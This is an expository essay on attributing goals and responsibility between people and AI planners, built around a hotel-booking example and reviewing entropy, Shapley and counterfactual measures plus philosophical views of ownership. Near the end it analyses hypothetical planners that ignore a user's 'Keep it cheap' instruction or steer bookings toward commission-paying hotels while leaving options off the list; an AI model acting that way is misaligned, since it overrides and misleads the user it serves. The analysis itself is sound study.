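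People often approve an AI's requests without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the number of requests. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files, so reading it might not have helped. People who do look at an AI's plan may not start with it. Four of the 12 people interviewed for *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviewed the AI's plan for a writing task first, while five focused on the finished draft first.

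A person may also read a suggestion without wanting it. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed treated the AI's suggestions as the default and kept those that didn't contradict what they had planned to say. For evidence that Ana endorsed a condition, an experimenter should therefore record separately whether she saw it, whether she could describe it afterwards, and whether she changed or rejected any others.

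To check whether she reads the conditions, the experimenter could add one she would almost certainly reject, such as a shared bathroom, and cancel the booking before she pays. If she approves that too, we can learn very little from her approval of free cancellation.

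## Calculating each party's share of the outcome

A transcript can show that the planner proposed free cancellation, but not how much the booking depended on that proposal. Some researchers try to measure this dependence by dividing an outcome between the people and machines that produced it. Whether a result such as "70% human" shows whose objective the team pursued depends on what the percentage measures.

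### What the machine's variables leave open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, base their measure on entropy, which is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For an outcome $Z$ it is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

If Ana's team books P and R equally often, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If it books P 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing P would usually be right. If it always books P, the entropy is zero.

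Now let $Y$ stand for all the automation's variables: what it measured, what it concluded and what it chose. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know them. The human's share is

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The model has no other source of uncertainty, so any uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's variables are known must come from the human. The human's share is 1 if the outcome is independent of those variables and 0 if they determine it completely.

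Suppose that over many trips the planner recommends P half of the time and R the other half, and Ana has the final say. Consider three ways she might behave:

- **She mostly follows it.** She accepts 90% of the recommendations and otherwise picks the other hotel. She still books each hotel half of the time, so the total is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation leaves 0.47 bits, and her share is 0.47.
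- **She ignores it and flips a coin.** Knowing the recommendation leaves the full 1 bit, so her share is 1.
- **She fixes the plan in advance.** She writes "Keep it cheap" for half of the trips and "Keep it close" for the rest. Each instruction leaves the planner only one suitable hotel, and she approves whatever it recommends. Knowing the recommendation leaves nothing open, so her share is 0.

The 0.47 is not a share of bookings, since Ana changed only one in ten.

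The coin flip earns her the maximum score, although her preferences affected none of the bookings, because the formula doesn't distinguish randomness from judgement. When she fixed the plan, her wishes determined every booking, but she scored zero because the recommendation already contained the information in her instruction. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the human's *unique* contribution, and here she makes none. The planner makes no unique contribution either, because anyone who knew her instructions could have predicted every hotel.

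Other firm habits also score badly. If Ana always books the hotel that the planner didn't recommend, her share is 0, because her booking can still be predicted from the recommendation. If she always books Q, whatever the planner recommends, the total entropy is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives her no score, even though her preference is the most definite.

Douer and Meyer designed the measure for systems such as alarms, which get their information from sensors rather than a person's instructions. To use it for goals, an experimenter would have to distinguish between what the planner learned from Ana and what it supplied itself.

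### Giving the shared information to the human

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, handle the shared information the opposite way. They start with how surprising an output $y$ would be if the AI model had received no human input, $I(y) = -\log p(y)$. They then calculate how surprising it is given the human's input $x$, and credit the human with the reduction:

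$$\text{human contribution} = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

When Ana's instruction fixes the plan, this calculation gives her a share of 1 instead of 0. In real chatbot conversations, a request to edit a text scored 92.86% and a request for creative writing scored 16.14%, which fits the intuition that someone asking for an edit has already supplied most of the content.

But this ratio also misses trade-offs. Suppose the planner would pick any of the four hotels with equal probability if Ana said nothing, which is 2 bits of surprise. "Near the venue" narrows the choice to Q or R, equally likely, which leaves 1 bit, so Ana's contribution is 50%. Now suppose the planner could have picked any of 1,024 hotels around the country, and her instruction again leaves only Q and R. The surprise falls from 10 bits to 1, and her contribution is 90%. The planner made the same choice between Q and R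 both times, and only that choice depended on the value of her minutes.

Xie and colleagues warn that an informational contribution is not the same as creativity or authorship. It isn't the same as a preference either.

### Skill and preference in one number

Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with a human who makes the final decision. Each party has a sensitivity, which is how well it tells the two apart, and a threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before engaging. The threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be, so it is part of the objective.

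If both parties weigh mistakes the same way and the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, a rational human's share falls below 20%. The human is formally in charge but has little reason to disagree. If the machine's sensitivity is three times the human's, the share is below 10% when their thresholds are similar, but rises to 40–50% when the thresholds differ more than tenfold. A human who disagrees with the machine's objective has good reason to overrule it, even if the machine is more sensitive.

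So the score depends on differences in both objectives and skill. A person with a 45% share could have different values from a very capable machine or the same values as a mediocre one.

It could also belong to someone making mistakes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to play quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. The experimenters controlled how accurate both the student and the system could be.

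| Student | System | Share if the student uses the system optimally | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Less accurate students with an accurate system had nearly four times the share they should have had. On average they would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the light. All the students earned points under the same rules, so it is hard to attribute the extra 34 percentage points to a different objective. They come mostly from students rejecting good advice.

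### Dividing a price difference

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the people who caused it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the procedure that researchers use to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Start from a reference case, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the result. Repeat this for every possible order and average. For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

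$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the result when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest keep their reference values.

Take the average hotel prices from the model swap. With "Keep it cheap" and model 1, the team pays 300 euros. With "Make it comfortable" and model 2, it pays 520. There are two orders in which to switch the instruction and the model:

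| Order | Change from the instruction | Change from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction first (300, 400, 520) | 100 | 120 |
| Model first (300, 340, 520) | 180 | 40 |
| Average | 140 | 80 |

Switching only the instruction adds 100 euros and switching only the model adds 40. Switching both adds 220, which is 80 more than the two separate gains combined. The Shapley value splits that 80 equally, so the instruction's share is 140 euros and the model's is 80.

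The same rule gives a single division of DALL-E 3's improvement over DALL-E 2. The model's share of the gain was either 51% or 88%, depending on whether the model or the prompts were changed first. Averaging the two orders attributes about 70% of the gain to the model and about 30% to people's longer prompts.

The Shapley value, which gives the equal split here, is the only division that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the whole difference. An input that never changes the price must get nothing. Inputs with interchangeable effects must get equal shares. If the price is the sum of two bills, say for the room and for breakfast, each input's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of the two bills.

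### Compared with what?

None of these requirements determines the reference case. If the reference model chooses as model 2 does, the team pays 340 euros in the reference case, the difference is 180, and swapping the model changes nothing. Alternatively, the reference instruction could already be "Make it comfortable", so that only the model changes.

| Reference case | Difference from 520 euros | Instruction's share | Model's share |
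|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it cheap", model 1 | 220 | 140 (64%) | 80 (36%) |
| "Keep it cheap", a model that chooses like model 2 | 180 | 180 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| "Make it comfortable", model 1 | 120 | 0 (0%) | 120 (100%) |

The same booking by the same team can therefore be entirely the instruction's doing or entirely the model's.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many versions of the Shapley value make its uniqueness meaningless in practice, because each version is the unique answer to a different question. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the reference heavily influences the shares and that the criteria for choosing one can be unclear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions, and that researchers should report the reference along with the result.

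Averaging over many references still requires choosing how to weight them. If we weight all four pairings of instruction and model equally, the average price is 390 euros. The outcome is 130 euros above that average, with 80 euros attributed to the instruction and 50 to the model. A different mix of pairings would change this split, as it changed the variance shares earlier.

A version that takes its averages from ordinary usage records can also give the model a share of an outcome it did not affect. Suppose two models both book hotel P at 300 euros when asked for "cheap" and hotel Q at 400 when asked for "comfortable". Half of the users ask for each, but everyone who wants comfort happens to use model 2 and everyone else uses model 1. The average price is 350 euros overall, 400 among people who asked for comfort, and also 400 among users of model 2. For a user who asked for comfort, this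 version attributes 25 of the 50 euros above the average to the user and 25 to the model, although swapping the model would change nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes, where seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the prediction but still received shares. An experimenter can avoid this by running every instruction with every model.

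The reference should depend on the question. When the question is what adding a planner changed, the natural reference is the human-only baseline. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use this baseline to assign blame. They compare a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about with one in which a human decides everything. They blame the shared system to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely, and reduce the blame if it also saves effort.

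They object to dividing blame by the Shapley value because whoever contributes more to a task may get more of the blame. They also add a standard for what each party should have known. If the AI decides a case wrongly without asking the human, they hold the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking responsible, even if the human would have made the same mistake. Asking would not have changed the outcome, so no causal share could justify this verdict, which rests on a norm that the AI should have asked. One could hold a planner to the same norm when it picks a trade-off without asking Ana, but that would be a judgement about how planners should behave, which no experiment can supply.

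### Following one decision through a collaboration

In the hotel example, a booking is a single step. In a longer collaboration, one decision also changes what everybody does afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) calculates how the effect of changing a single decision reaches the outcome.

Their main example is a simulated clinician who treats a patient for sepsis with an AI assistant. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, which the patient receives unless the clinician overrides it. In one case, the treatment failed. The researchers estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation.

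To divide this effect, they work out what the AI and the clinician would have done in later rounds if the override had happened. They then replay the original case with those later decisions but without the override. This raises the probability of success by about 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. The other 54.4% comes from how the override would have changed the patient's state.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the part of the effect that runs through later choices between the clinician and the AI, and the AI gets the larger share. If the clinician should have foreseen the effect on the patient but not the AI's reactions, they would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision: the 54.4% that runs through the patient plus the 19.1% that runs through the clinician's own later choices.

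Calculating these numbers requires an assumption about luck, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments. Suppose half of all patients recover under treatment A and half under treatment B, and one patient has just failed to recover under A. B would also have failed if the same patients are unlucky under both treatments, but it would have worked if the patients who fail under A are exactly those who recover under B. A clinical trial can't distinguish these cases, because each treatment would show a 50% recovery rate in both.

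Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the sources of luck are independent and that luck ranks outcomes consistently, so that a luckier draw never leads to a lower-ranked outcome under any treatment. In the example, this implies that B would have failed. They had to choose the rankings themselves, but five other randomly chosen sets led to similar conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions don't depend much on the choice of rankings, but it doesn't test the underlying assumptions about luck.

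Their other experiment is closer to Ana's case because it includes a language model as the planner. The planner chooses which coloured objects two software agents pick up in a small grid and where they deliver them. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending that agent to the green delivery point. Yet the calculation attributed all of the effect through later decisions to the agent that carried the object and none to the planner.

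This follows from how the method isolates each party's effect. To find the planner's effect alone, it holds the agent's movements fixed, so a new instruction changes nothing. It finds the agent's effect by using the movements the agent would have made after receiving the new instruction. The method therefore counts the planner's influence as part of the agent's share. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead, they again traced the whole effect to the agent's response.

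If Ana reads a recommendation and makes the booking herself, this method would credit its influence to her. If the planner books unless she objects, the credit would go to the planner, just as the simulated clinician's share of later decisions fell to zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely. The hotel and the trade-off behind it could be the same in both cases. (Douer and Meyer's measure would give the same result for both arrangements, because it doesn't depend on who presses the button.)

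### Dividing an objective instead of an outcome

All these methods divide an outcome, such as a hotel, a price or a patient's recovery. To divide an objective, an experimenter has to divide the trade-off itself. That requires estimating a weight for each pairing of instruction and model, under a stated assumption about how objectives lead to choices.

Suppose the estimated weights, in euros per minute, are 5 for "Keep it cheap" with model 1, 7 for "Keep it cheap" with model 2, 10 for "Make it comfortable" with model 1, and 20 for "Make it comfortable" with model 2. The weight rises by 15 from the first pairing to the last, and the Shapley value attributes 9 of this to the instruction and 6 to the model. Dividing weights instead of prices also helps keep incompetence, such as booking S, from affecting the shares.

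Unlike prices, weights have no natural unit, so the calculated shares can depend on the unit we choose. We could also express Ana's trade-off as the minutes she would walk to save a euro. The four estimates would then be 0.2, 0.14, 0.1 and 0.05, and the instruction's share would rise from 60% to 64%. The difference is small here but can grow when the weights are further apart, so an experimenter should check whether the conclusion holds in other units.

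The experimenter also has to trace the planner's information about Ana. If the planner infers her preferred weight from her past bookings, swapping models while keeping her records fixed can lead the experimenter to attribute her own preference to the model that infers it better. The experimenter should treat her records as a separate input, which can be replaced with another traveller's while the instruction and the model stay the same.

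Finally, the reference also needs to be an objective, such as Ana's own weight or the weight another planner would have used under the same instruction. The choice matters most when a planner's default happens to match what she wanted. There is then no difference to divide if the reference is her own weight, but measured against a thriftier planner's weight, the whole difference is attributed to the planner she used.

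## From a measured share to a claim about whose goal it is

In the last calculation, the model accounted for 6 of the 15 euros per minute by which the team's weight rose, or 40%. It is tempting to conclude that the goal of a short walk is 40% the planner's. That would be a goal attribution, a claim about whether a goal belongs to the human, the AI, the developer or the team. Getting there from a measured share takes an argument:

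1. Changing the planner changes the team's trade-offs.
2. Whatever changes the trade-offs is a source of the team's objective.
3. A source of the objective partly owns the goal.
4. So the planner partly owns the goal.

Saying that a party "owns" a goal means only that the goal counts as that party's own. It doesn't determine who is to blame for the result, since people are often to blame for things they never aimed at.

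Experiments can test the claim that changing the planner changes the trade-offs. The claim is hard to doubt when instructions are vague, because the estimated weights in *PriceBench* differ so much between models. If Ana states a weight and every planner follows it, the claim is false for her team and the argument doesn't apply. But swapping models cannot test the rest of the argument, which depends on what "source" and "own" mean.

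### A planner that rolls dice

Suppose Ana's weight is exactly 100/13, or about 7.69 euros per minute. P and Q then both have a total of about 492 euros, and she doesn't mind which she gets. One planner breaks such ties in favour of the cheaper room, and another picks between them at random with equal odds. Switching from the first planner to the second raises the average price from 300 euros to 350, but this doesn't reflect a change in trade-offs, because both planners use the same ranking, in which P and Q are tied.

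Now suppose the die sets the trade-off itself. Ana asks for a hotel near the venue without stating a weight, and the planner rolls the die. On a low number it uses 5 euros per minute for the whole trip and books P, and on a high number it uses 20 and books R. If a source is anything that would have changed the objective had it been different, the die is a source.

The argument that a source of the goal partly owns it works only if "source" changes meaning partway through. At first, a source is whatever changes the trade-offs. That includes the die, which doesn't partly own the goal because a die doesn't rank hotels. Ownership would follow if "source" meant only something whose own aims the objective expresses, but a model swap can't show that the planner is a source in that sense. A planner with a settled taste for short walks and a planner that happened to roll a six would produce the same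 booking.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine with a randomizing algorithm can be responsible for the harm it does, even though they can't predict or control it. Similarly, a developer who built the die into the planner may be responsible for Ana's 25-minute walk. But the developer didn't prefer P to R, just as friends who toss a coin to choose a restaurant don't prefer the one they end up in.

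### Teachers, advertisers and developers

Dice are an easy case because, unlike a teacher, they have no aims. Suppose a biology teacher takes a girl birdwatching, and forty years later she still gets up at five to look for bitterns. She wouldn't have this goal without the teacher, who intended her to have it, but it is hers. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about parents. Parents play a key causal role in making their children who they are, but an adult child is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold the parents responsible for what that child does. List is writing about responsibility for actions, but the reasoning seems to apply to goals too.

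Unlike a teacher, an advertiser has a further goal that its influence serves. If an advertisement for R persuades Ana that a minute is worth 20 euros, her booking serves both her wish to walk less and the hotel's wish to fill rooms. Ana and the hotel each fully own their respective goals. Neither goal is part of the other, because Ana doesn't care about occupancy rates and the hotel doesn't care how far she walks. Saying that a source partly owns the goal wrongly assumes that there is only one goal to divide.

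Developers can resemble either. One developer may tune a planner towards quiet streets because users sleep better there, and another may tune it towards hotels that pay commission. The two could have the same influence on the team's weight. Deciding whose goal it is therefore requires some other link between a party and a goal, or at least a better account of which influences count. There are five serious candidates for this link or account.

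### Dividing the goal by causal share

The simplest option is to keep causal shares and repair the argument. People often divide credit for joint work by contribution. A trip also seems less Ana's own if she settled only one of six trade-offs than if she settled all six, even though she clicked "book" in both cases. Causal shares capture this difference in degree, and an experimenter can calculate them without a theory of what goes on inside Ana or the planner.

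Shapley or entropy shares from a model swap would favour this view if they stayed roughly the same under any reasonable reference case. So far they haven't. Depending on the reference case, the same booking was attributed entirely to the instruction or entirely to the model.

The main objection comes from the die and the teacher. A defender can exclude the die by counting only causes that have aims, and the teacher by counting only causes still at work when the team chooses. The planner still counts, if it has aims at all. But the second rule also excludes a developer who finished tuning the planner last spring. It is hard to find a rule that includes this developer and excludes the teacher without mentioning the developer's aims. A rule that mentions them makes ownership depend on aims, and the size of the causal share then matters much less.

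### Authority and endorsement

On a second view, a goal belongs to whoever authorized its pursuit or endorses it. A lawyer who negotiates a house purchase pursues the client's goal, no matter how many of the ideas are the lawyer's. Nyholm compares two children being watched by their parents, one playing with toys because it wants to and the other raking leaves because a parent told it to. The raking child serves the parent's goal, even if the child does nearly all the work. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car is like the raking child, because the passenger decides to go to the grocery store and somebody can always stop the car. By this standard, Ana's planner is working on her goal.

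But authorizing is different from endorsing. Ana authorizes the planner when she gives it the right to book, and she endorses a trade-off when she knows what it is and accepts it as her own. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why people often authorize without endorsing. In its model, a boss has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the options and proposes one. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate with probability $e$. The boss picks her own favourite if she knows what the projects are worth, and otherwise accepts the proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be far worse. She always has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority when he knows and she doesn't, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$.

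Suppose Ana reads the listings on 20% of her trips and the planner reads them every time. The planner then has real authority on 80% of trips. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that both would pick the same hotel, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. Ana gets her favourite hotel on a share of trips equal to

$$0.2 + 0.8\alpha$$

This is 60% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 100% if $\alpha$ is 1, while the planner's real authority is 80% in both cases. We therefore can't infer how often the planner serves Ana's goal from how often it controls the decision.

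Aghion and Tirole write that an overloaded boss "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Endorsement that makes a goal one's own can't be involuntary, so approval alone isn't enough to establish ownership, and neither is leaving a booking in place. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, observe that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, but doing so may be expensive. Suppose the planner has booked R, and Ana would have to pay 60 euros to switch. If her weight is 13, R is only 16 euros worse for her than Q, so she keeps it. If her weight is 5, R is 115 euros worse than P, so she cancels. Even if she knows all the alternatives, keeping R shows only that no other hotel is more than 60 euros better for her.

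A test of endorsement should therefore make switching free and tell people what they would gain and lose. An experimenter could ask users for their preferences beforehand, book P for a random half and R for the rest, and then show everyone the prices and walking times of all the hotels. If people end up in the hotel that fits their earlier answers, whichever one they were first booked into, their acceptance is good evidence of what they want. If nearly everyone keeps their original booking, acceptance mostly reflects the default. Satisfaction ratings can't replace this test, since participants in *Project Deal* rated the weaker model's deals as just as fair as the stronger model's.

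The most serious difficulty is that the planner can produce the endorsement. If a conversation moves Ana's weight from 5 to 20, she will accept R knowing the prices in full. A defender can require that she would still accept it after learning how the conversation changed her mind and after the effect has had time to fade. This excludes the crudest manipulation, but many people know that an advertisement made them like a product and still like it.

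Asking people whether they endorse a goal can also lead them to endorse it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. Dennett argues that people often have to state a desire more precisely than they feel it, and that they then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they stated. Ana may never have had a view on 15 euros per minute until a researcher asked whether she endorsed it. Showing her the hotels without the number is safer.

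### Which part would keep going

When a new government takes office and the transport ministry keeps promoting the same bypass, people conclude that the bypass was the ministry's idea. This suggests a third view, that a goal belongs to whichever part of the team would keep pursuing it if the other parts changed.

Testing this requires swapping the people as well as the models. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben each use the same two planners. If the team's weight is 20 whenever Ana asks and 6 whenever Ben does, the trade-off depends on the person. If the weight is 20 with one planner and 6 with the other, whoever asks, the trade-off depends on the planner. The experimenter should also test how the team responds to obstacles. For example, if hotel R is full, a team pursuing a short walk should look for another hotel close to the venue.

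Habits and goals both persist across users, but something that pursues a goal changes its methods to get the same kind of result. A planner that always books the first hotel on the page, for Ana, Ben and everybody else, is following a habit, because it books that way whatever the result.

The test is harder to apply when a planner keeps using a goal it learned from someone, or when a person's own goal changes. A planner that has learned Ana's weight from fifty trips will go on using it if Ben borrows her account. One could reply that the test should include telling the planner that Ben is travelling, and that if it then drops Ana's weight, the goal was hers and not the planner's. But Ana may want a short walk only because she has a blister this week, and that goal is still hers even though it won't last. Persistence therefore seems to be good evidence of whose goal it is, but not what makes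 the goal theirs.

### The team as the owner

A team's choice can imply a trade-off that neither member holds. A planner with a weight of 20 shortlisted R and Q, and Ana, with a weight of 5, picked Q. That booking implied a weight between 7.69 and 15. If a goal appears only when the two work together, perhaps it belongs to them jointly.

List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that companies, churches and states really can be agents over and above their members. List's later paper argues briefly for this view on the grounds that social scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals. If we need a property to explain how something behaves, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property.

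A group's view can also differ from what most of its members think. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third colleague, Carla, will share a hotel. They agree to book R if Q is too far away and they can afford R.

| | Is Q too far? | Can we afford R? | Book R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict their agreement. To be consistent, the group has to overrule a majority on something. If it votes only on the two reasons, it books R, which two of the three oppose. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgement on a question can't in general depend only on what its members think about that question.

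We can test whether Ana and her planner form such a group by changing the menu. They book Q when all four hotels are available. When only P and Q are available, the planner lists both and Ana picks P. So adding R and S, neither of which they book, changes their choice from P to Q. No single ranking of the hotels can produce both choices, because it would have to put P above Q and Q above P. The weight between 7.69 and 15 came from one menu, and this team has no stable objective of its own. A team would be a much better candidate if one weight fitted its choices across many menus and neither member's own weight did.

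Working together isn't enough to make a group an agent. List notes that when workers strike or villagers cooperate on a public good, the agents are still the individuals. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, acquiescence by the members, authorization of a voice, construction of that voice and a capacity for commitment. Ana's planner speaks for the pair when it writes to the hotel, but only Ana is committed to paying.

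Some philosophers doubt the argument even for companies. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's core inference is invalid. A group may have to believe something that few of its members believe, but facts about the members could still predict what the group believes. Anyone who knows the voting rule and the three sets of answers in the table can work out that the group books R. Similarly, Townsend doubts that Pettit avoids making group agents either redundant or mysterious.

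The best reply is to look at larger teams that last longer than one booking. Suppose a company's travel desk has a written policy, staff who enforce it and a planner that applies it. If the desk's trade-offs stay the same after the company replaces both the staff and the model, and the desk corrects bookings that break the policy, treating it as an agent is at least a very efficient way to explain what it does. Whether the planner would be a member of that agent or part of its equipment is an open question, and was among the topics of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop the Institute for Ethics in AI held in Oxford in July 2025.

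### Attribution as a way of predicting

Dennett suggests that we can predict what something will do by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He calls this the intentional strategy. In his view, anything whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. On this view, the right goal to attribute to the team is the one that best predicts what it does next.

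One advantage of this view is that its main assumption is explicit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't identify an objective, but Dennett doesn't rely on behaviour alone. His basic rule is to attribute to something the desires it ought to have, which rules out the interpretation that Ana secretly hates every hotel she praises.

The natural measurement is how well each attribution predicts new bookings, and MEG is one way to score it. The new bookings should be ones we couldn't easily predict without the attribution. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that stays where it is because it supposedly wants to remain at the centre of the civilized world. Attributing this desire to the lectern correctly predicts that it won't move, but we already knew that. Similarly, if a team has only ever chosen from the same four hotels at the same prices, attributing a weight to it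 adds little to our predictions until the prices change.

Prediction can also help locate a goal. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate every movement a stockbroker makes while ordering 500 shares in General Motors. If they don't realise that a different person could have placed the same order in a different way, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, if any of ten planners would have booked Q for Ana, an observer who attributes the booking to one planner's tastes has missed a pattern.

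Still, two attributions may predict equally well. If a planner always does what Ana wants, we predict the same behavior whether we say that Ana wants a short walk and the planner serves her, or that the team wants a short walk. Dennett accepts that rival interpretations can be about equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. He denies that this makes attribution subjective, because how well each interpretation predicts is objective.

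List objects that successful interpretation is only evidence of agency. He holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Dennett answers that successful prediction ends up requiring a good deal of internal structure. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so we can interpret its states in many ways. As it gains more ways to learn about the room and act on it, fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one is left. This is a reasonable answer about whether a planner has goals at all, but it is less help to Ana. She may want to know whose goal it was so that she can complain to the right party, and if two interpretations predict equally well, she still won't know.

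### Three disputed bookings

The differences between the views matter most when the planner and Ana would choose differently. Consider three cases:

- **The unnoticed default.** Ana asks for a hotel near the venue. The planner books P and never mentions Q or R.
- **The ignored instruction.** Ana writes "Keep it cheap", and the planner books R. It does this every time, so we can't put it down to an occasional slip.
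- **The commission.** Ana asks for a hotel near the venue. Every hotel pays the planner's developer 15% of the price, so R earns the developer 78 euros and P only 45. The developer has tuned the planner to favour expensive rooms, and it books R.

The table shows who owns the trade-off between price and walking on each view.

| | Unnoticed default | Ignored instruction | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
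| Causal share | Mostly the planner | The planner | The planner or the developer, depending on what the experimenter swaps |
| Authority and endorsement | Unsettled until Ana knows the alternatives | Not Ana | The developer |
| Persistence | The planner, if it does the same for other users | The planner | The developer, if the tuning follows the commission |
| Group agency | Nobody, unless the team has a stable objective | Not the team | The developer, if it is a company |
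| Prediction | The planner, if its leaning predicts bookings for other users | The planner | The developer, if commission predicts how it tunes the planner |

The unnoticed default causes the most disagreement. A defender of the authority view could say that Ana authorized any reasonable hotel, and P is one. But she can't have endorsed paying less than 7.69 euros per minute when she didn't know there was a choice. The experimenter can settle this in her case by showing her Q and R. If she says she would have taken P anyway, the trade-off is hers from then on, though the planner's causal share of the booking doesn't change.

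When the planner ignores "Keep it cheap", none of the views makes the trade-off Ana's. The planner keeps favouring R whatever she writes, and she hasn't accepted the result. She can still cancel, so she has formal authority but not real authority over the trade-off. The comparison with the child raking leaves is also weaker here, since a child who flattens the flower beds every time isn't doing the parent's gardening in any useful sense. Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control, at least indirectly, and can update or stop. Ana can only stop using the planner, whereas the developer can fix it.

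The commission adds the developer as a third party, and an ordinary model swap can't separate the developer's influence from the planner's. Swapping one company's planner for another's changes both the model and its tuning, so the experimenter would attribute the whole effect to the planner. To separate the two, the experimenter would need to compare the same model with and without the commission tuning.

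Even that comparison doesn't show who is pursuing the commission. Suppose Q raises its rate to 25% and now pays 100 euros, more than R's 78. If the planner reads the new rates and switches to Q, it is pursuing the commission itself. If it keeps booking R until the developer releases a retuned version, the planner only prefers expensive rooms, and the commission is the developer's goal. If that preference came from the training data and the developer never noticed it, nobody was pursuing the commission, and only causal shares could still make the developer a part-owner.

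Nyholm discusses a similar arrangement, in which a traveller owns a self-driving car but the manufacturer monitors and updates it. He writes that the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means. He leaves open which of them is more responsible, but suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who can best observe what it does and who understands how it works. Ana can stop her planner, but the answer to nearly every other question is the developer. The division into ends and means also fits hotel choices poorly. R may be just a means of sleeping near the venue, but it cost her 220 euros more than P.

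Aghion and Tirole's model includes this conflict of interest. The subordinate may recommend a project because it benefits him, and when his interests differ enough from his boss's, he does better by not helping her become informed. A planner that favours commission and leaves Q off the list would fit that pattern, except that the developer benefits. Telling Ana about the commission and showing her Q would restore some of her real authority. If she still chose R for the short walk, she would be making the trade-off herself, though the commission would still be the developer's goal.

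All five views are therefore consistent with the claims that sleeping somewhere near the venue was Ana's goal and that the trade-off in the last two cases wasn't hers when the planner made the booking. They differ on who owns the parts of the objective she didn't choose.

### Can one percentage express ownership?

A percentage suits something that parties divide, such as a price difference, where more for one means less for the other. Goals aren't divided this way. Ana can fully want a short walk while the developer fully wants the commission, and R gives both of them what they want. Calling the booking 60% hers and 40% the developer's would misdescribe both of their goals.

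The views also lead to different numbers. Suppose the planner chooses the hotel on 80 of 100 trips without Ana reading the listings. An experimenter later shows her the alternatives for those 80 trips, and she rejects the planner's choice on 20. The experimenter also swaps the model and attributes 40% of a change in the team's weight to the planner. We could call the goal 80% the planner's by real authority, 25% by lack of endorsement or 40% by causal share. The average of the three, about 48%, is not a meaningful measure.

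Even with only one of these measures, a single figure for a trip has to combine several trade-offs. Ana may have settled the price limit while the planner settled the cancellation terms and the neighbourhood. Averaging them requires judging how much each one matters, which is another trade-off Ana never stated.

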